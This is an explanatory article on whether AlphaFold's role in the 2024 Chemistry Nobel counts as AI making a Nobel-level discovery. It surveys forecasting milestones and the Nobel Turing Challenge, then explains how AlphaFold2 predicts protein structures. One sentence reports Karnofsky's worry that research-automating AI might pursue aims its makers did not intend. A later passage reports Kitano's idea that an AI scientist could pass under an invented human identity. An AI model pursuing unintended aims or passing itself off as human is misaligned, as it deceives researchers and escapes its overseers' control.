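# AlphaFold and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry as a test of whether AI has made a Nobel-level discovery

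## The 2024 chemistry prize and the question it raises

AlphaFold is a program that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, the molecules that carry out most of the chemical processes in living things. Researchers at Google DeepMind, an artificial intelligence (AI) company in London, created it. In October 2024 two of them, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, won half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting protein structures with it. Some people who forecast AI progress treat "AI makes a Nobel-level discovery" as a milestone that would show machines doing science at the highest level. They disagree about whether the 2024 prize means that milestone has been reached.

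### Proteins and their shapes

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. Cells build proteins from about 20 kinds of amino acid, following instructions in DNA, and a chain can contain anywhere from tens of amino acids to several thousand. Their order is the protein's sequence. The chain folds into a three-dimensional structure, which gives the protein its function. Some proteins make up muscle, horn or feathers, others act as hormones or antibodies, and many are enzymes, which drive the chemical reactions of life (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *They have revealed proteins’ secrets through computing and artificial intelligence*, 2024).

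A protein's shape matters because proteins work by touching other molecules. An enzyme typically has a pocket that holds the molecule it acts on, and a molecule of the wrong shape will not fit. Many drugs work by filling the pocket of a harmful protein, so they are much easier to design when chemists know the protein's shape. In Leiden University's *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to an AI model* (2024), Gerard van Westen, a professor of medicinal chemistry, compares the fit to a key in a lock.

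For decades, finding a protein's shape was slow. John Kendrew and Max Perutz produced the first three-dimensional models of proteins in Cambridge at the end of the 1950s, using X-ray crystallography. The researcher purifies a protein, gets it to form a crystal, sends X-rays through the crystal and calculates the positions of the atoms from the way the rays scatter. A single structure often took years, and for some proteins the method did not work at all. Reading protein sequences, meanwhile, became quick. According to the Academy's scientific background to the award, *Computational Protein Design and Protein Structure Prediction* (2024), biologists had identified more than 200 million protein sequences by the time of the prize, while the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of structures found by experiment, held about 200,000. That is roughly one known structure for every thousand known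 sequences.

The American chemist Christian Anfinsen made a protein unfold, let it fold up again, and found that it took the same shape every time. In 1961 he concluded that the amino acid sequence alone determines the shape. If so, someone who knows the sequence should be able to work out the shape without an experiment. But checking every possible shape is impractical. Cyrus Levinthal calculated in 1969 that a chain of only 100 amino acids could in theory take at least 10^47 different shapes. A chain that tried them at random would need longer than the age of the universe to find the right one, yet proteins in a cell fold in milliseconds.

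Protein structure prediction means working out a protein's final shape from its sequence. Explaining how or why the chain folds into that shape is a different problem, though newspapers often call both the "protein folding problem". AlphaFold predicts the shape, but as The Hindu's *Tools to design proteins, predict structure win 2024 chemistry Nobel* (2024) points out, such programs do not explain why a protein adopts one structure rather than another.

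### What a neural network is

AlphaFold is a neural network, a program that turns an input into an output by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable values called weights, combines the results and passes them to the next layer. A large network has millions of weights or more, and programmers do not set them individually.

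Training sets the network's weights. The computer runs the network on an example whose correct answer people already know, measures how far the output is from that answer, and changes every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times. If the training goes well, the network then gives good answers for examples that were not in its training data. For AlphaFold2, the 2020 version that the prize rewarded, the training data were protein sequences and the structures that experimenters had found over half a century.

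People therefore choose a neural network's design, its training data, and the measure of error, but they do not write the rules by which it reaches its answers. Often they cannot say afterwards what those rules are. This is a large part of why it is hard to say who achieved what in the AlphaFold case.

### The award

The Academy announced the prize on 9 October 2024. According to its press release, *They cracked the code for proteins’ amazing structures* (2024), one half went to David Baker of the University of Washington in Seattle "for computational protein design". The other half went jointly to Hassabis and Jumper, both of Google DeepMind, "for protein structure prediction". Three laureates is the most the rules allow for one prize.

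The prize money was 11 million Swedish kronor, which Live Science's *2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry awarded to scientists* (2024) put at about $1.06 million. Baker received half, or 5.5 million kronor. Hassabis and Jumper shared the other half, which would be 2.75 million kronor each, a quarter of the prize, if split equally.

Baker's half of the prize concerns the reverse problem. He starts from a shape he wants and looks for a sequence that will fold into it. In 2003 his group used this approach to make a protein unlike any found in nature. His work also relied on a computer program, Rosetta, but nobody seems to have asked whether Rosetta deserved the prize. The argument about AI concerns the half that went to DeepMind.

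In announcing that half of the prize, the Academy wrote in its press release that Hassabis and Jumper "have developed an AI model to solve a 50-year-old problem". This wording credits the two people and treats the model as something they made. The Academy also credited them with the predictions, writing that with the model's help they had been able to predict the structures of virtually all the 200 million known proteins. The official citation names the achievement as the prediction of protein structures and mentions neither AlphaFold nor AI. It leaves open how much of the achievement lay in building the program and how much in what the program then produced. Alfred Nobel's will allows for either, since the chemistry prize is for the most important chemical "discovery or improvement", a phrase that Nobel Prize Outreach's *The secrets of proteins* (2024) quotes for schools.

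The 2024 physics prize went to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton for early work on neural networks. Physics Today's *Chemistry Nobel honors protein design and modeling* (2024) drew attention to the link between that work and its use in chemistry. The physics prize has less bearing on the milestone because it honoured the invention of techniques, not a discovery about nature made by a neural network. The AlphaFold half of the chemistry prize remains the closest case, as neither the chemistry nor the physics prize in 2026 was for AI. The chemistry prize went to Henri Kagan and Kenso Soai, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences announced in *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2026* (2026), and the physics prize went to Francis Halzen for work on subatomic particles at the South Pole, as Fortune reported.

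### Why forecasters watch for discoveries

Forecasters care whether machines can make scientific discoveries because of what might follow if they could. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Holden Karnofsky (2021), a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tried to forecast when AI might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He focused on AI that could do essentially all the human work behind scientific and technological progress, which he called PASTA, a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement".

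The reason for this choice is that new ideas drive technological progress, and the supply of people able to have them grows slowly. A company can run as many copies of a program as its computers can handle. If programs could do the research, the shortage of researchers would no longer limit progress, and some of the research would go into making better programs. Karnofsky thought the result could be an explosion in scientific progress, with grave dangers if the systems pursued aims their makers had not intended.

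Anyone who takes this possibility seriously will want early signs of it. A major discovery by an AI system is a natural candidate, partly because the system could not have copied a true discovery from a textbook. But one great discovery is far short of automating research as a whole. AI could reach this milestone without being able to automate research, and that concern applies to the whole AlphaFold case.

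Forecasters have to resolve their questions, that is, settle them as yes, no or a date according to written criteria. "Has AI won a Nobel Prize?" looks much better for this purpose than "Has AI begun to do real science?", which is too vague to resolve. The prize is famous and has a date attached, and the judges are scientists with no stake in the forecast. For these reasons, people have set Nobel-discovery milestones: forecast questions, challenges and definitions that count as met when AI makes a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.

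The prize still has two drawbacks as a marker: delay and eligibility. The 2024 prize came four years after AlphaFold2's decisive success in 2020, which is fast; Baker waited 21 years after his 2003 protein. Omar Yaghi, who shared the 2025 chemistry prize, said in *Could an AI ever win a Nobel prize?* (Grove, 2026) that he did not expect AI to shorten the wait much, because it takes time to show that a result has lasting value. A forecaster who counts only awarded prizes may therefore recognise an AI discovery decades late, which is why many milestones refer to a discovery *worthy* of the prize. In addition, only living people, organisations and institutions can receive a Nobel Prize at present, so no program could have won in 2024.

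### The puzzle

Most people who discuss the first Nobel-level discovery by AI still talk about it as something to come. But researchers have already used an AI system to obtain a result that won a Nobel Prize, which on the face of it should count as such a discovery.

The 2024 award settled one question on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, but left a related one open. *Will the creators of any iteration of AlphaFold win a Nobel Prize before 2030?* was resolved as yes. *When will an AI win a Nobel prize for the first time?* (2022) stayed open, and in mid-2026 its median forecast was June 2039, with the middle half of forecasts running from November 2029 to 2081. Only 70 people had taken part, so the date deserves little weight. The second question is also about an AI *winning*, which is a stricter standard than an AI making a discovery that deserves to win.

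TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic co-founder says AI-enabled breakthrough worthy of a Nobel Prize possible* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in May 2026 that people and AI working together would achieve a Nobel-level breakthrough within a year. AlphaFold already looks like such a collaboration, so Clark presumably had something different in mind. Grove grants that AI has already been "involved in" prizewinning discoveries but asks about the first *self-directed* one, which is a stricter standard.

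One answer is that AI has already made a Nobel-level discovery, in 2024 or really in 2020, and that people have been slow to admit it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences supported this view in its scientific background, writing that AlphaFold2 "can be viewed as the first real scientific breakthrough of artificial intelligence". Some amateur forecasters had come to a similar view before the award. In the comments on *AI: Major scientific discovery by 2030*, a play-money betting market whose creator asked for work worthy of a Nobel Prize, one trader argued that protein folding should count and that the market should perhaps have paid out already. Another thought that a Nobel for AlphaFold would settle the matter.

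The other short answer is that people won a prize for building a tool. Jenna Ahart wrote in Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?* (2025) that the 2024 awards were for the scientific strides behind AI systems, "not for ones made by AI". The laureates Hassabis and Jumper, writing with colleagues in *AlphaFold: Five years of impact* (2025), likewise describe the program as their first major proof that AI can be "a powerful tool to advance science". The Academy's remark about a breakthrough of artificial intelligence supports the first camp less than it seems to, because earlier in the same sentence the Academy calls AlphaFold2 an ingenious piece of engineering by Jumper, Hassabis and their coworkers. Leiden University gave both answers in one news item, naming an AI model as the winner in the headline and the model's inventors in the opening paragraph.

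The two camps mostly agree about what happened but disagree about what the milestone requires. If it requires only that a machine produced an important enough result, there is a strong case that the 2024 prize meets it. The case looks weaker if the machine must also have chosen the problem, be capable of discoveries in other fields, or have received the credit.

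## What the published milestones require

Some of the Nobel-discovery milestones were written as questions to bet on, some to measure expert opinion, and others to persuade researchers to build something. Their wordings differ most in how much of the work the machine has to do.

### Any major result

*AI: Major scientific discovery by 2030*, a question on the play-money betting site Manifold, sets one of the looser milestones. Its creator gave one sentence of criteria. The work must deserve a Nobel Prize and belong to "a legitimate field", which excludes "some obscure theorem" and technical tasks such as managing a fusion reactor. The criteria specify how major the discovery must be but not how it comes about, and the title has no verb, so traders cannot tell whether AI must make the discovery or only play some part in it. One trader asked for clearer criteria, and another asked whether protein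 folding counted or the discovery had to be "bigger than that". Traders at one point put the chance at 86%, but because the criteria are so vague, that figure partly reflects their guesses about how the creator will judge.

Manifold's *Major physics discovery thanks to AI by the end of 2025?* could resolve yes even if AI played only a very small part in the discovery. The person who would settle the question gave an example involving the LSST, a telescope survey of the southern sky that produces 15 terabytes of data a night, far more than astronomers could look through. It would count if a program that hunts for anomalies picked out a handful of objects behaving oddly, and these led physicists to abandon the standard theory of the universe. The program would only have found where to look, while people would have worked out what the objects meant and made the case against the old theory.

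### Solving and assisting in mathematics

Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but forecasters have a close substitute in the Millennium Prize Problems, seven unsolved questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. The institute offered $1 million for the first correct solution to each, and by late 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. Because everyone agrees that solving another would be a major result, forecasters can argue about how much help to allow the machine without also arguing about whether the result is important.

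Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, published forecasts by 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. They run the panel, known as LEAP, to replace bold claims about AI with precise forecasts that can turn out wrong. They asked the experts how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The question appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The median forecast for 2040 was 60%, with a quarter of the experts above 81% and another quarter below 30%.

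The AI proofs of 2026 have made these forecasts out of date. In November, a proof obtained with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of the prime numbers and is one of the seven problems. The panel's wording suits a result like this because it requires only that the machine's share be substantial, so nobody has to work out exactly how much of the proof came from the machine rather than from mathematicians.

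Two other questions about the same problems are stricter. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a millennium problem* (2024) requires an AI system "operating independently" to produce a proof or disproof that is published in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. Journals can take years to check a major proof, so the question could stay open long after mathematicians have accepted the result. Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2035?* is more exact about independence. People may design the AI and train it on publicly available knowledge, but they may not help while it works on the problem.

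This distinction is useful, but it still allows a lot of human help. People who build a system for a single problem can put much of what they already know about that problem into the design and then step back. The system would then find the answer unassisted, in the question's sense, even though people had worked on the same problem for years.

### Winning the prize itself

The Metaculus question *When will an AI win a Nobel prize for the first time?* opened on 26 March 2022. Under the title's wording, the AI itself must win, and no program is currently eligible, so forecasters have to predict the Nobel institutions' rules as well as the progress of AI. In mid-2026 they gave a 13.6% chance that it would happen after 2199 or never. Some of that probability must reflect doubt that a committee would ever name a machine, however capable.

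The question of whether AlphaFold's creators would win was about crediting people. Manifold's version required the official Nobel website to list the creators as winners "specifically for their contributions" to a version of the program, regardless of how much the program itself had done. Anyone can look up the list of laureates, but it contains very little about how a discovery was made.

### The Nobel Turing Challenge

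The most developed milestone comes from Hiroaki Kitano, a biologist and chief executive of Sony AI. In a 2016 article, he called for an AI system that could make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, arguing that human minds are too limited to search the huge number of possible hypotheses. *Nobel Turing Challenge* (Kitano, 2021) formalized this as a challenge to develop "AI Scientists" that can carry out research autonomously "to make major scientific discoveries and win a Nobel Prize by 2050".

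Kitano wants such machines built, and he uses the prize as a symbol of the level he has in mind. He thinks the value lies in machines that make discoveries continuously, and he writes that neither a single discovery nor rediscovering what people already know would be enough. Some of the machines' discoveries must reach the level of a Nobel Prize, but he does not expect machines to make every major discovery.

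Kitano uses two laboratory robots, Adam and Eve, to explain what he means by autonomy. Adam looked for the genes behind certain yeast enzymes, and Eve tested existing drugs against neglected tropical diseases. Adam could form a hypothesis, then plan and run an experiment to test it. Kitano still calls both robots highly automated rather than autonomous, because people had designed the problem and the whole process in detail.

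Kitano expects machines to gain autonomy gradually. He describes most of the AI that scientists used in 2021 as a tool that carried out separate tasks, such as sorting images, under full instruction. A semi-autonomous system would be given a problem but would decide how to investigate it, including which hypotheses to test first and which experiments to run. A more autonomous system would also decide what to investigate next. He adds that even a system left to run freely might never be completely autonomous, because its owners' intentions would still influence it. This is presumably why he writes "highly autonomous" rather than "fully autonomous".

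Kitano suggests that a suitable instruction for a semi-autonomous system would be to find a way to turn one given type of body cell into another. Shinya Yamanaka shared a Nobel Prize in 2012 for very similar work. He found four proteins that turn ordinary cells back into something like embryonic stem cells. Kitano describes this research as a well-defined goal followed by search and optimisation. A machine could therefore make a Nobel-level discovery on a problem that people gave it and still lack the autonomy Kitano hopes for.

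He wants the machine to choose its own problems because, he argues, scientists pick questions that look valuable and so miss discoveries that come only after several dull ones. A machine could test many hypotheses without ranking them by expected importance, and some would lead to findings that nobody had thought to look for. If people set the problems, the machine is less likely to find anything unexpected.

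Stefan Hell, who shared the 2014 chemistry prize, has a different idea of what a discoverer does. In his interview with Grove, he said that making a Nobel-worthy discovery "is not just making the discovery". He said the scientist also has to recognise that the finding matters and show how it will change science. He gave the example of the Vikings, who reached America centuries before Columbus and reported what they had found, but "the world didn't change". By his standard, a machine that produced a great result among a million minor ones, without identifying it, would not have made a Nobel-worthy discovery.

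Kitano's challenge partly meets this objection, because he sets two goals. The first is a machine that does research with high autonomy and makes discoveries at scale. The second is a machine that chooses strategically what to study and can explain, in publications and by other means, why a discovery is valuable and how the machine reached it. He thinks a machine that did both would be almost comparable to a top human scientist.

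Kitano asks whether an AI scientist would pass the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum's version of the Turing test. In the original test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. In Feigenbaum's later version, the judge is an expert and the conversation is about the expert's own field.

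Kitano reasons that scientists can judge one another's work from publications and messages, and a machine might produce both. His example is Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of the digital currency bitcoin, who published the idea online. People took it seriously although nobody had met the author. A company could likewise invent a human identity for its AI scientist, and other researchers might never find out. Kitano would consider the challenge practically achieved when the Nobel committee has to guard against confusing AI scientists with human ones.

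Kitano also hopes that machines will do science in a way no human would. That hope is compatible with his challenge if the comparison with human scientists is about quality, and his summary of the challenge does ask for science "indistinguishable from the quality" of the best human work. A committee could then mistake a machine for a great scientist because of its results, even if its methods were strange.

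Others have adopted the challenge in slightly different words. *AI could soon be making major scientific discoveries*, an article by Cristianini from shortly before the 2024 prize ceremony, quotes a group at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, that invited researchers to join it in "developing AI systems capable of making Nobel quality scientific discoveries". The systems should do this "highly autonomously", at a level comparable or superior to the best human scientists, by 2050. *The Stockholm Declaration on AI for Science*, by King, Kitano and colleagues, uses almost the same words to describe a workshop on the challenge near Stockholm in October 2023. This version requires only that a system be *capable* of Nobel-quality discoveries, not that anyone win a prize, but it is hard to see how its makers could demonstrate that capability without at least one such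 discovery.

### From the question to the analysis

Yolanda Gil, an AI researcher at the University of Southern California, thinks an AI scientist would have to oversee the research from beginning to end before it could be credited with a discovery, according to Scientific American. It would have to decide which questions to answer, which experiments to run and which data to analyse. As Gil said, AI tools already helped with almost all of these steps in 2025, but she requires one system to be in charge of them all.

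Doug Downey of the Allen Institute for AI and his colleagues tested 57 AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The agents completed particular research tasks about 70% of the time, but succeeded only about 1% of the time when they had to produce an idea, plan and run the experiment, analyse the data and write a full report. Those agents are now well out of date, but the result explains why Gil and others would not treat help with each step as evidence that a machine can carry out a whole research project.

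Research funders need a working definition too. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research for the British government, invited proposals from teams that already had an AI scientist. C2D3's *AI Scientists Funding Call* lists the abilities each system needed, from forming a hypothesis and designing experiments to interpreting the results and writing a report that placed them in the existing literature. This list looks much like Gil's. But in *AI Scientist*, ARIA let applicants specify the research area and problem, because current systems were often specialised. It also required each final report to state clearly what any human had done.

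A system can run an entire investigation in ARIA's sense even if people chose the problem, but Gil's definition does not allow people to choose it. The rule about declaring human actions is sensible, and forecasting questions would be easier to resolve if more discoveries came with such a declaration.

### Rediscovering relativity

Demis Hassabis, one of the AlphaFold laureates, has proposed a different kind of test, for recognising artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In a July 2025 interview, published as Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, he suggested giving a system everything people had written up to 1900 to "see if it could come up with special relativity and general relativity". Special relativity, which Albert Einstein published in 1905, describes how measurements of space and time depend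 on the observer's motion. General relativity, which he completed in 1915, explains gravity as the curvature of space and time.

Hassabis later moved the cutoff date to 1911. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that at a summit in India he proposed training an AI only on knowledge up to that year and seeing whether it could independently arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did four years later. If it could, he said, that would be AGI. The later date makes the test easier in one respect, because the training data would already include special relativity and Einstein's early attempts to extend it to gravity, though the system would still have to find general relativity itself. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reported in August that Hassabis was again proposing an Einstein test and expected AGI within two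 to three years.

General relativity is a hard case because Einstein had so few observations to work from. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) uses it to separate three kinds of reasoning. Deduction applies a known rule to a case, induction draws a rule from many cases and their results, and abduction invents a hypothesis to explain observations. Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, argues that the data were too scarce for induction to produce general relativity, and that deduction could not have produced the theory's starting assumptions because it needs assumptions to begin from, so Einstein had to make what Zahavy calls a jump.

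Zahavy thinks a modern large language model could plausibly work out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions if someone gave it those assumptions. He argues that it could not invent the assumptions, however much computing power it had. He bases this on one historical case, and Hassabis's test would be a way to check it. Spektrum's *Grenzen des maschinellen Entdeckens* describes research on whether language models trained only on historical knowledge can reproduce great discoveries.

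Because the answer is already known, physicists could compare the machine's theory with Einstein's at once, without waiting decades to see whether it lasted. But the test would be difficult to run fairly. A few later texts in the training data could reveal the answer, and so could the wording of the task, since people who know the solution also know which clues mattered. Passing would also add nothing to physics. Kitano excludes rediscovery from his challenge largely for this reason, as he wants machines that explore questions nobody has answered.

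Einstein's theory of relativity would not have satisfied a forecaster waiting for a prize either. He won the Nobel Prize in Physics for 1921, but the committee cited his explanation of the photoelectric effect instead.

In the 2025 interview, Hassabis also suggested testing whether a system could invent a game as deep and elegant as Go. He said he would look for a system that could do several such things, "not just one domain". Experts would then search it for weaknesses. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has described powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. This standard concerns only ability, so a system could meet it without having discovered anything.

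### Five conditions

These milestones cannot all be ranked on a single scale from loose to strict. The Metaculus question about winning is very strict about who gets the credit, but its title does not specify how the AI must work. Hassabis's test would require a feat that hardly any human could match, but the result would be more than a century old. It is clearer to separate the five conditions that the wordings combine.

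*Significance* means that the result is important enough and new enough for a Nobel Prize. Almost every wording includes importance, though judges may disagree about what makes a result important. Bengt Nordén, a former chair of the Nobel Committee for Chemistry, looks for usefulness, impact and the potential to lead to further understanding. Newness is easy to overlook because a forecaster would normally take it for granted, but Hassabis's test deliberately leaves it out.

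*Machine contribution* means that the AI system itself produced the decisive result. A program that only pointed astronomers to odd objects would not meet this condition, although it could satisfy the "thanks to AI" question. The decisive result can come from systematic screening rather than a flash of insight. Cristianini points out that screening by people helped find artemisinin, a malaria drug, and prontosil, an early antibiotic, and that both led to Nobel Prizes. It would be unfair to dismiss the same kind of work when a machine does it.

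*Autonomy* means that the AI system chose the problem and directed the work, with little or no human steering. The definitions differ most on this condition. The Manifold question about Millennium Prize Problems supplies the problem but rules out help during the solution. ARIA wanted a machine that could run the investigation, and Gil also wants it to pick the question. A machine could do one without the other, so it is worth checking separately who chose the problem and who directed the work.

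*Generality* means that the system can make discoveries on many kinds of problem. Hassabis states this condition explicitly, while Kitano is less explicit. Kitano wants a continuous flow of discoveries and calls Adam and Eve special-purpose machines, but he would start with the molecular mechanisms of biology, and a system could make many discoveries without leaving that field. Generality may be the most important of the five conditions for a forecaster interested in the automation of science as a whole, but it is missing from most of the wordings.

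*Recognition* means that a prize or the scientific community credits people or the machine with the discovery. It comes after the discovery and adds nothing to what the machine did, but it lets outsiders check that experts take the result seriously. The wording has to specify who receives the credit, because "AI winning a Nobel" could mean a prize for the system itself or for the people who built it.

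None of the milestones requires all five conditions in full. The table shows what each milestone requires, with "open" where the wording leaves this unclear.

| Milestone | Significance | Machine contribution | Autonomy | Generality | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics discovery "thanks to AI", Manifold | Yes | No, help is enough | No | No | Open |
| *AI: Major scientific discovery by 2030* | Yes | Open | Open | No | No |
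| Millennium problem with AI help, Murphy and colleagues | Yes, in mathematics | Substantial help is enough | No | No | No |
| Millennium problem without help, Manifold | Yes, in mathematics | Yes | Only while solving a given problem | No | No |
| Millennium problem by an independent AI, Metaculus | Yes, in mathematics | Yes | Only while solving a given problem | No | Journal publication |
| An AI wins a Nobel Prize, Metaculus | Yes | Open | Open | No | Yes, to the machine |
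| Alan Turing Institute's wording, quoted by Cristianini | Yes | Yes | Yes | Open | No |
| Nobel Turing Challenge, Kitano | Yes, repeatedly | Yes | Yes | In part | As a symbol |
| Gil's requirement, in Scientific American | Yes | Yes | Yes, including the choice of question | No | No |
| Hassabis's relativity test, on the Lex Fridman Podcast | Important but not new | Yes | In part, since people set the test | Yes, with other feats | No |

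## How AlphaFold2 predicts a structure, and how accurately

Whether AlphaFold2 meets the conditions of significance and machine contribution depends on what it does and how often it is right. A small protein, a chain of 100 amino acids, can illustrate each step of its prediction. Biochemists call each amino acid in a chain a residue, so this protein has residues 1 to 100.

In *The Annotated AlphaFold2*, Hayduk (2026) reaches a number as large as Levinthal's 10^47 possible shapes by assuming that each residue can take only three positions relative to the one before it. The chain then has 3^100 possible shapes, or about 5 × 10^47.

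Some researchers had tried to get round this problem by simulating the forces between the atoms, so that the simulated chain would fold as a real one does. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Shaw and coworkers folded several small proteins correctly this way in 2010, but the method needed far too much computing for larger ones. AlphaFold2 predicts a structure without trying out all the shapes or simulating the folding. It starts by collecting evidence, mostly from evolution, about which residues end up close together.

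### Evidence from related proteins

The program first searches databases for protein sequences that resemble the one it has received. Jumper, Evans and colleagues built one of these databases themselves, sorting about 2.2 billion sequences into 66 million families (*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, 2021). Some of the sequences come from DNA that biologists collected in bulk from soil and seawater.

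The proteins in a family descend from a common ancestor, and mutations have usually changed their sequences much more than their shapes. The program lines up the sequences in a table called a multiple sequence alignment, in which each row is one protein and each column is one position in the chain. Gaps mark where some proteins have lost or gained residues. For the 100-residue protein, the table has 100 columns and typically hundreds or thousands of rows.

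The columns contain information about shape because residues that touch tend to mutate together. Suppose residue 12 has a negative charge and residue 71 a positive one, and the attraction between them helps hold the folded protein together. A mutation that makes residue 12 positive would push the two apart, and the protein might stop working. If residue 71 then becomes negative, the attraction returns. Organisms with both changes do better than organisms with only one, so over millions of years columns 12 and 71 change together. This pattern suggests that the two residues touch, although they are 59 places apart in the chain.

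Biologists had this idea by the early 1990s, but for about 20 years predictions based on it were unreliable, partly because columns can also vary together indirectly. If residue 12 touches residue 71, and residue 71 touches residue 40, then columns 12 and 40 will show some correlation even if those two residues never touch. By 2016 researchers had better statistics for separating direct from indirect correlations, and many were also using neural networks. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, more than 45% of the contacts that the best methods predicted that year were real, and in 2018 70% were.

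AlphaFold2 can also start from templates, which are known structures of related proteins. Hayduk writes that it uses up to four, but that they add little when the alignment has many rows.

### The table of pairs

AlphaFold2 keeps a second table alongside the alignment, the pair representation, with one cell for every pair of residues. A chain of 100 residues has 100 × 100, or 10,000, cells. Each cell holds a list of numbers, with meanings set by training, that describes how the two residues relate, including how far apart they are likely to be.

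Without a template, each cell of the pair table at first contains only which two amino acids it refers to and how many places apart they are in the chain. A part of the network called the Evoformer then fills in the rest. Its 48 blocks have the same design, and each revises both the alignment and the pair table before passing them to the next.

The Evoformer combines information using a method called attention. To update one entry, the network scores each entry it could draw on, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of what those entries contain. Training determines how the network computes the scores, and so which entries count most. Large language models use the same method to combine information from different words in a text.

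Each block first applies attention along the rows of the alignment, which combines information from different positions in one protein, and then down the columns, which combines information from different proteins at one position. In the row step, the network also computes a number from the pair table's cell for each two positions and adds it to their attention score. If the cell for residues 12 and 71 indicates that they are close, each can have more influence on the other's update.

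The network then passes information the other way, from the alignment to the pair table. For every two columns of the alignment, it multiplies numbers from one column by numbers from the other within each protein, averages the products over all the proteins, and adds the result to the cell for that pair of residues. The products tend to cancel out when the columns change independently, but not when they change together in many species.

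Earlier programs took this step only once. AlphaFold2 repeats it in every block, so improving the pair table improves the network's interpretation of the alignment, and vice versa.

### Triangles

The pair table could still contain contradictions. For example, if it puts residues A and B 5 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre) apart and residues B and C 6 Å apart, then the distance from A to C must be between 1 Å, if A and C lie in the same direction from B, and 11 Å, if they lie in opposite directions. If the table puts A and C 20 Å apart, no arrangement of three points can match it, so at least one of the distances is wrong.

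A network that updated each cell separately could not easily detect this, so AlphaFold2 revises the cell for A and C using the cells for A and B and for B and C. It does the same with every other residue in place of B. In the 100-residue protein, each of the 10,000 cells has about 100 such triangles, so one update combines about a million of them. If most of the triangles fit a distance of about 8 Å, the 20 Å value is likely to change.

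In simplified form, the update for residues i and j is:

z(i, j) ← z(i, j) + g(i, j) × L[ Σₖ a(i, k) × b(j, k) ]

Here z(i, j) is the cell for residues i and j. The numbers a(i, k) and b(j, k) come from the cells that link i and j to a third residue, k, and the sum runs over every k. L combines the results using trained weights, and g(i, j), which lies between 0 and 1, controls how much of the update the network adds to the cell. The table has separate cells for (i, k) and (k, i), so a second version of the update uses the cells for the same pairs in the opposite order. Each block also applies attention to the triangles, so that some third residues can count more than others.

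The design makes it easier for the network to learn consistent answers, but no rule in the program forces the table to obey the geometry of triangles. The cells store numbers from which the network can work out distances, not the distances themselves. The triangle update also takes a lot of computing, more than any other operation in the program, according to Hayduk.

### From the table to the atoms

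After the last block, the network passes the pair table and the alignment's row for the target protein to the structure module, which places the atoms in space. The module treats each residue's backbone as a rigid triangle of three atoms, with a position and an orientation. At the start, all 100 triangles lie at the same point and face the same way. The module then moves and turns them in eight rounds. All eight rounds use the same weights (*A Model-Centric Review of Deep Learning for Protein Design*, 2025).

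Meanwhile, the module lets neighbouring triangles drift apart, although in a real protein a chemical bond joins them. Jumper and colleagues call this a "residue gas". In an intact chain, turning one residue in the middle would move everything after it. With separate pieces, the network can correct all parts of the protein at the same time.

The structure module uses a form of attention whose scores depend on the distances between points attached to the triangles, so residues that are close together in the current structure tend to influence each other more. Because these distances stay the same however the whole protein is turned, the network does not have to learn separately what the protein looks like from every direction.

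The program then places the side chains, the parts that differ from one amino acid to another. Chemists already know the lengths of the bonds and most of the angles between them, so the program treats these as fixed. It predicts only the angles by which parts of each amino acid rotate around its bonds, at most seven per amino acid, and calculates the positions of the atoms from them. Finally, a conventional physics program slightly adjusts the structure to remove impossible bonds and overlapping atoms. Jumper and colleagues found that this does not make the structure more accurate.

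AlphaFold2 then feeds its results back in and runs the whole network again, a step called recycling. The new pass starts with the previous pair table, the previous row for the target protein and the distances in the structure just predicted. With four passes through 48 blocks, the data goes through 192 blocks in all.

To see how a prediction develops inside the network, Jumper and colleagues trained extra structure modules that produced a structure after every block. For LmrP, a bacterial transport protein, the network had the right structure within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, it rearranged the pieces many times and needed nearly all the blocks to reach its final structure.

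### How training measures an error

Training requires a single number, called the loss, that measures how wrong a prediction is. Comparing atomic coordinates directly would give a terrible score to a perfect prediction that happened to face another way. Aligning the whole predicted structure with the true one first would fix this, but if the program had predicted two halves of a protein correctly and got only the angle between them wrong, no single alignment would show that both halves were right.

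AlphaFold2's main loss therefore compares the structures many times. The computer takes one residue, lines up its predicted triangle with the true one, and measures how far every atom then is from its true position. It repeats this for each residue in turn and averages the results. The formula for this frame-aligned point error, or FAPE, is:

FAPE = average over all i and j of min( d(i, j), 10 Å ) ÷ 10 Å

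In this formula, d(i, j) is the distance between the predicted and true positions of atom j when the two structures are aligned on residue i. An atom 3 Å out counts as 0.3 in the average, and any atom 10 Å or more out counts as 1. According to Hayduk, a few badly misplaced atoms would dominate the training without this limit, although the limit on backbone errors does not apply in about a tenth of the training batches.

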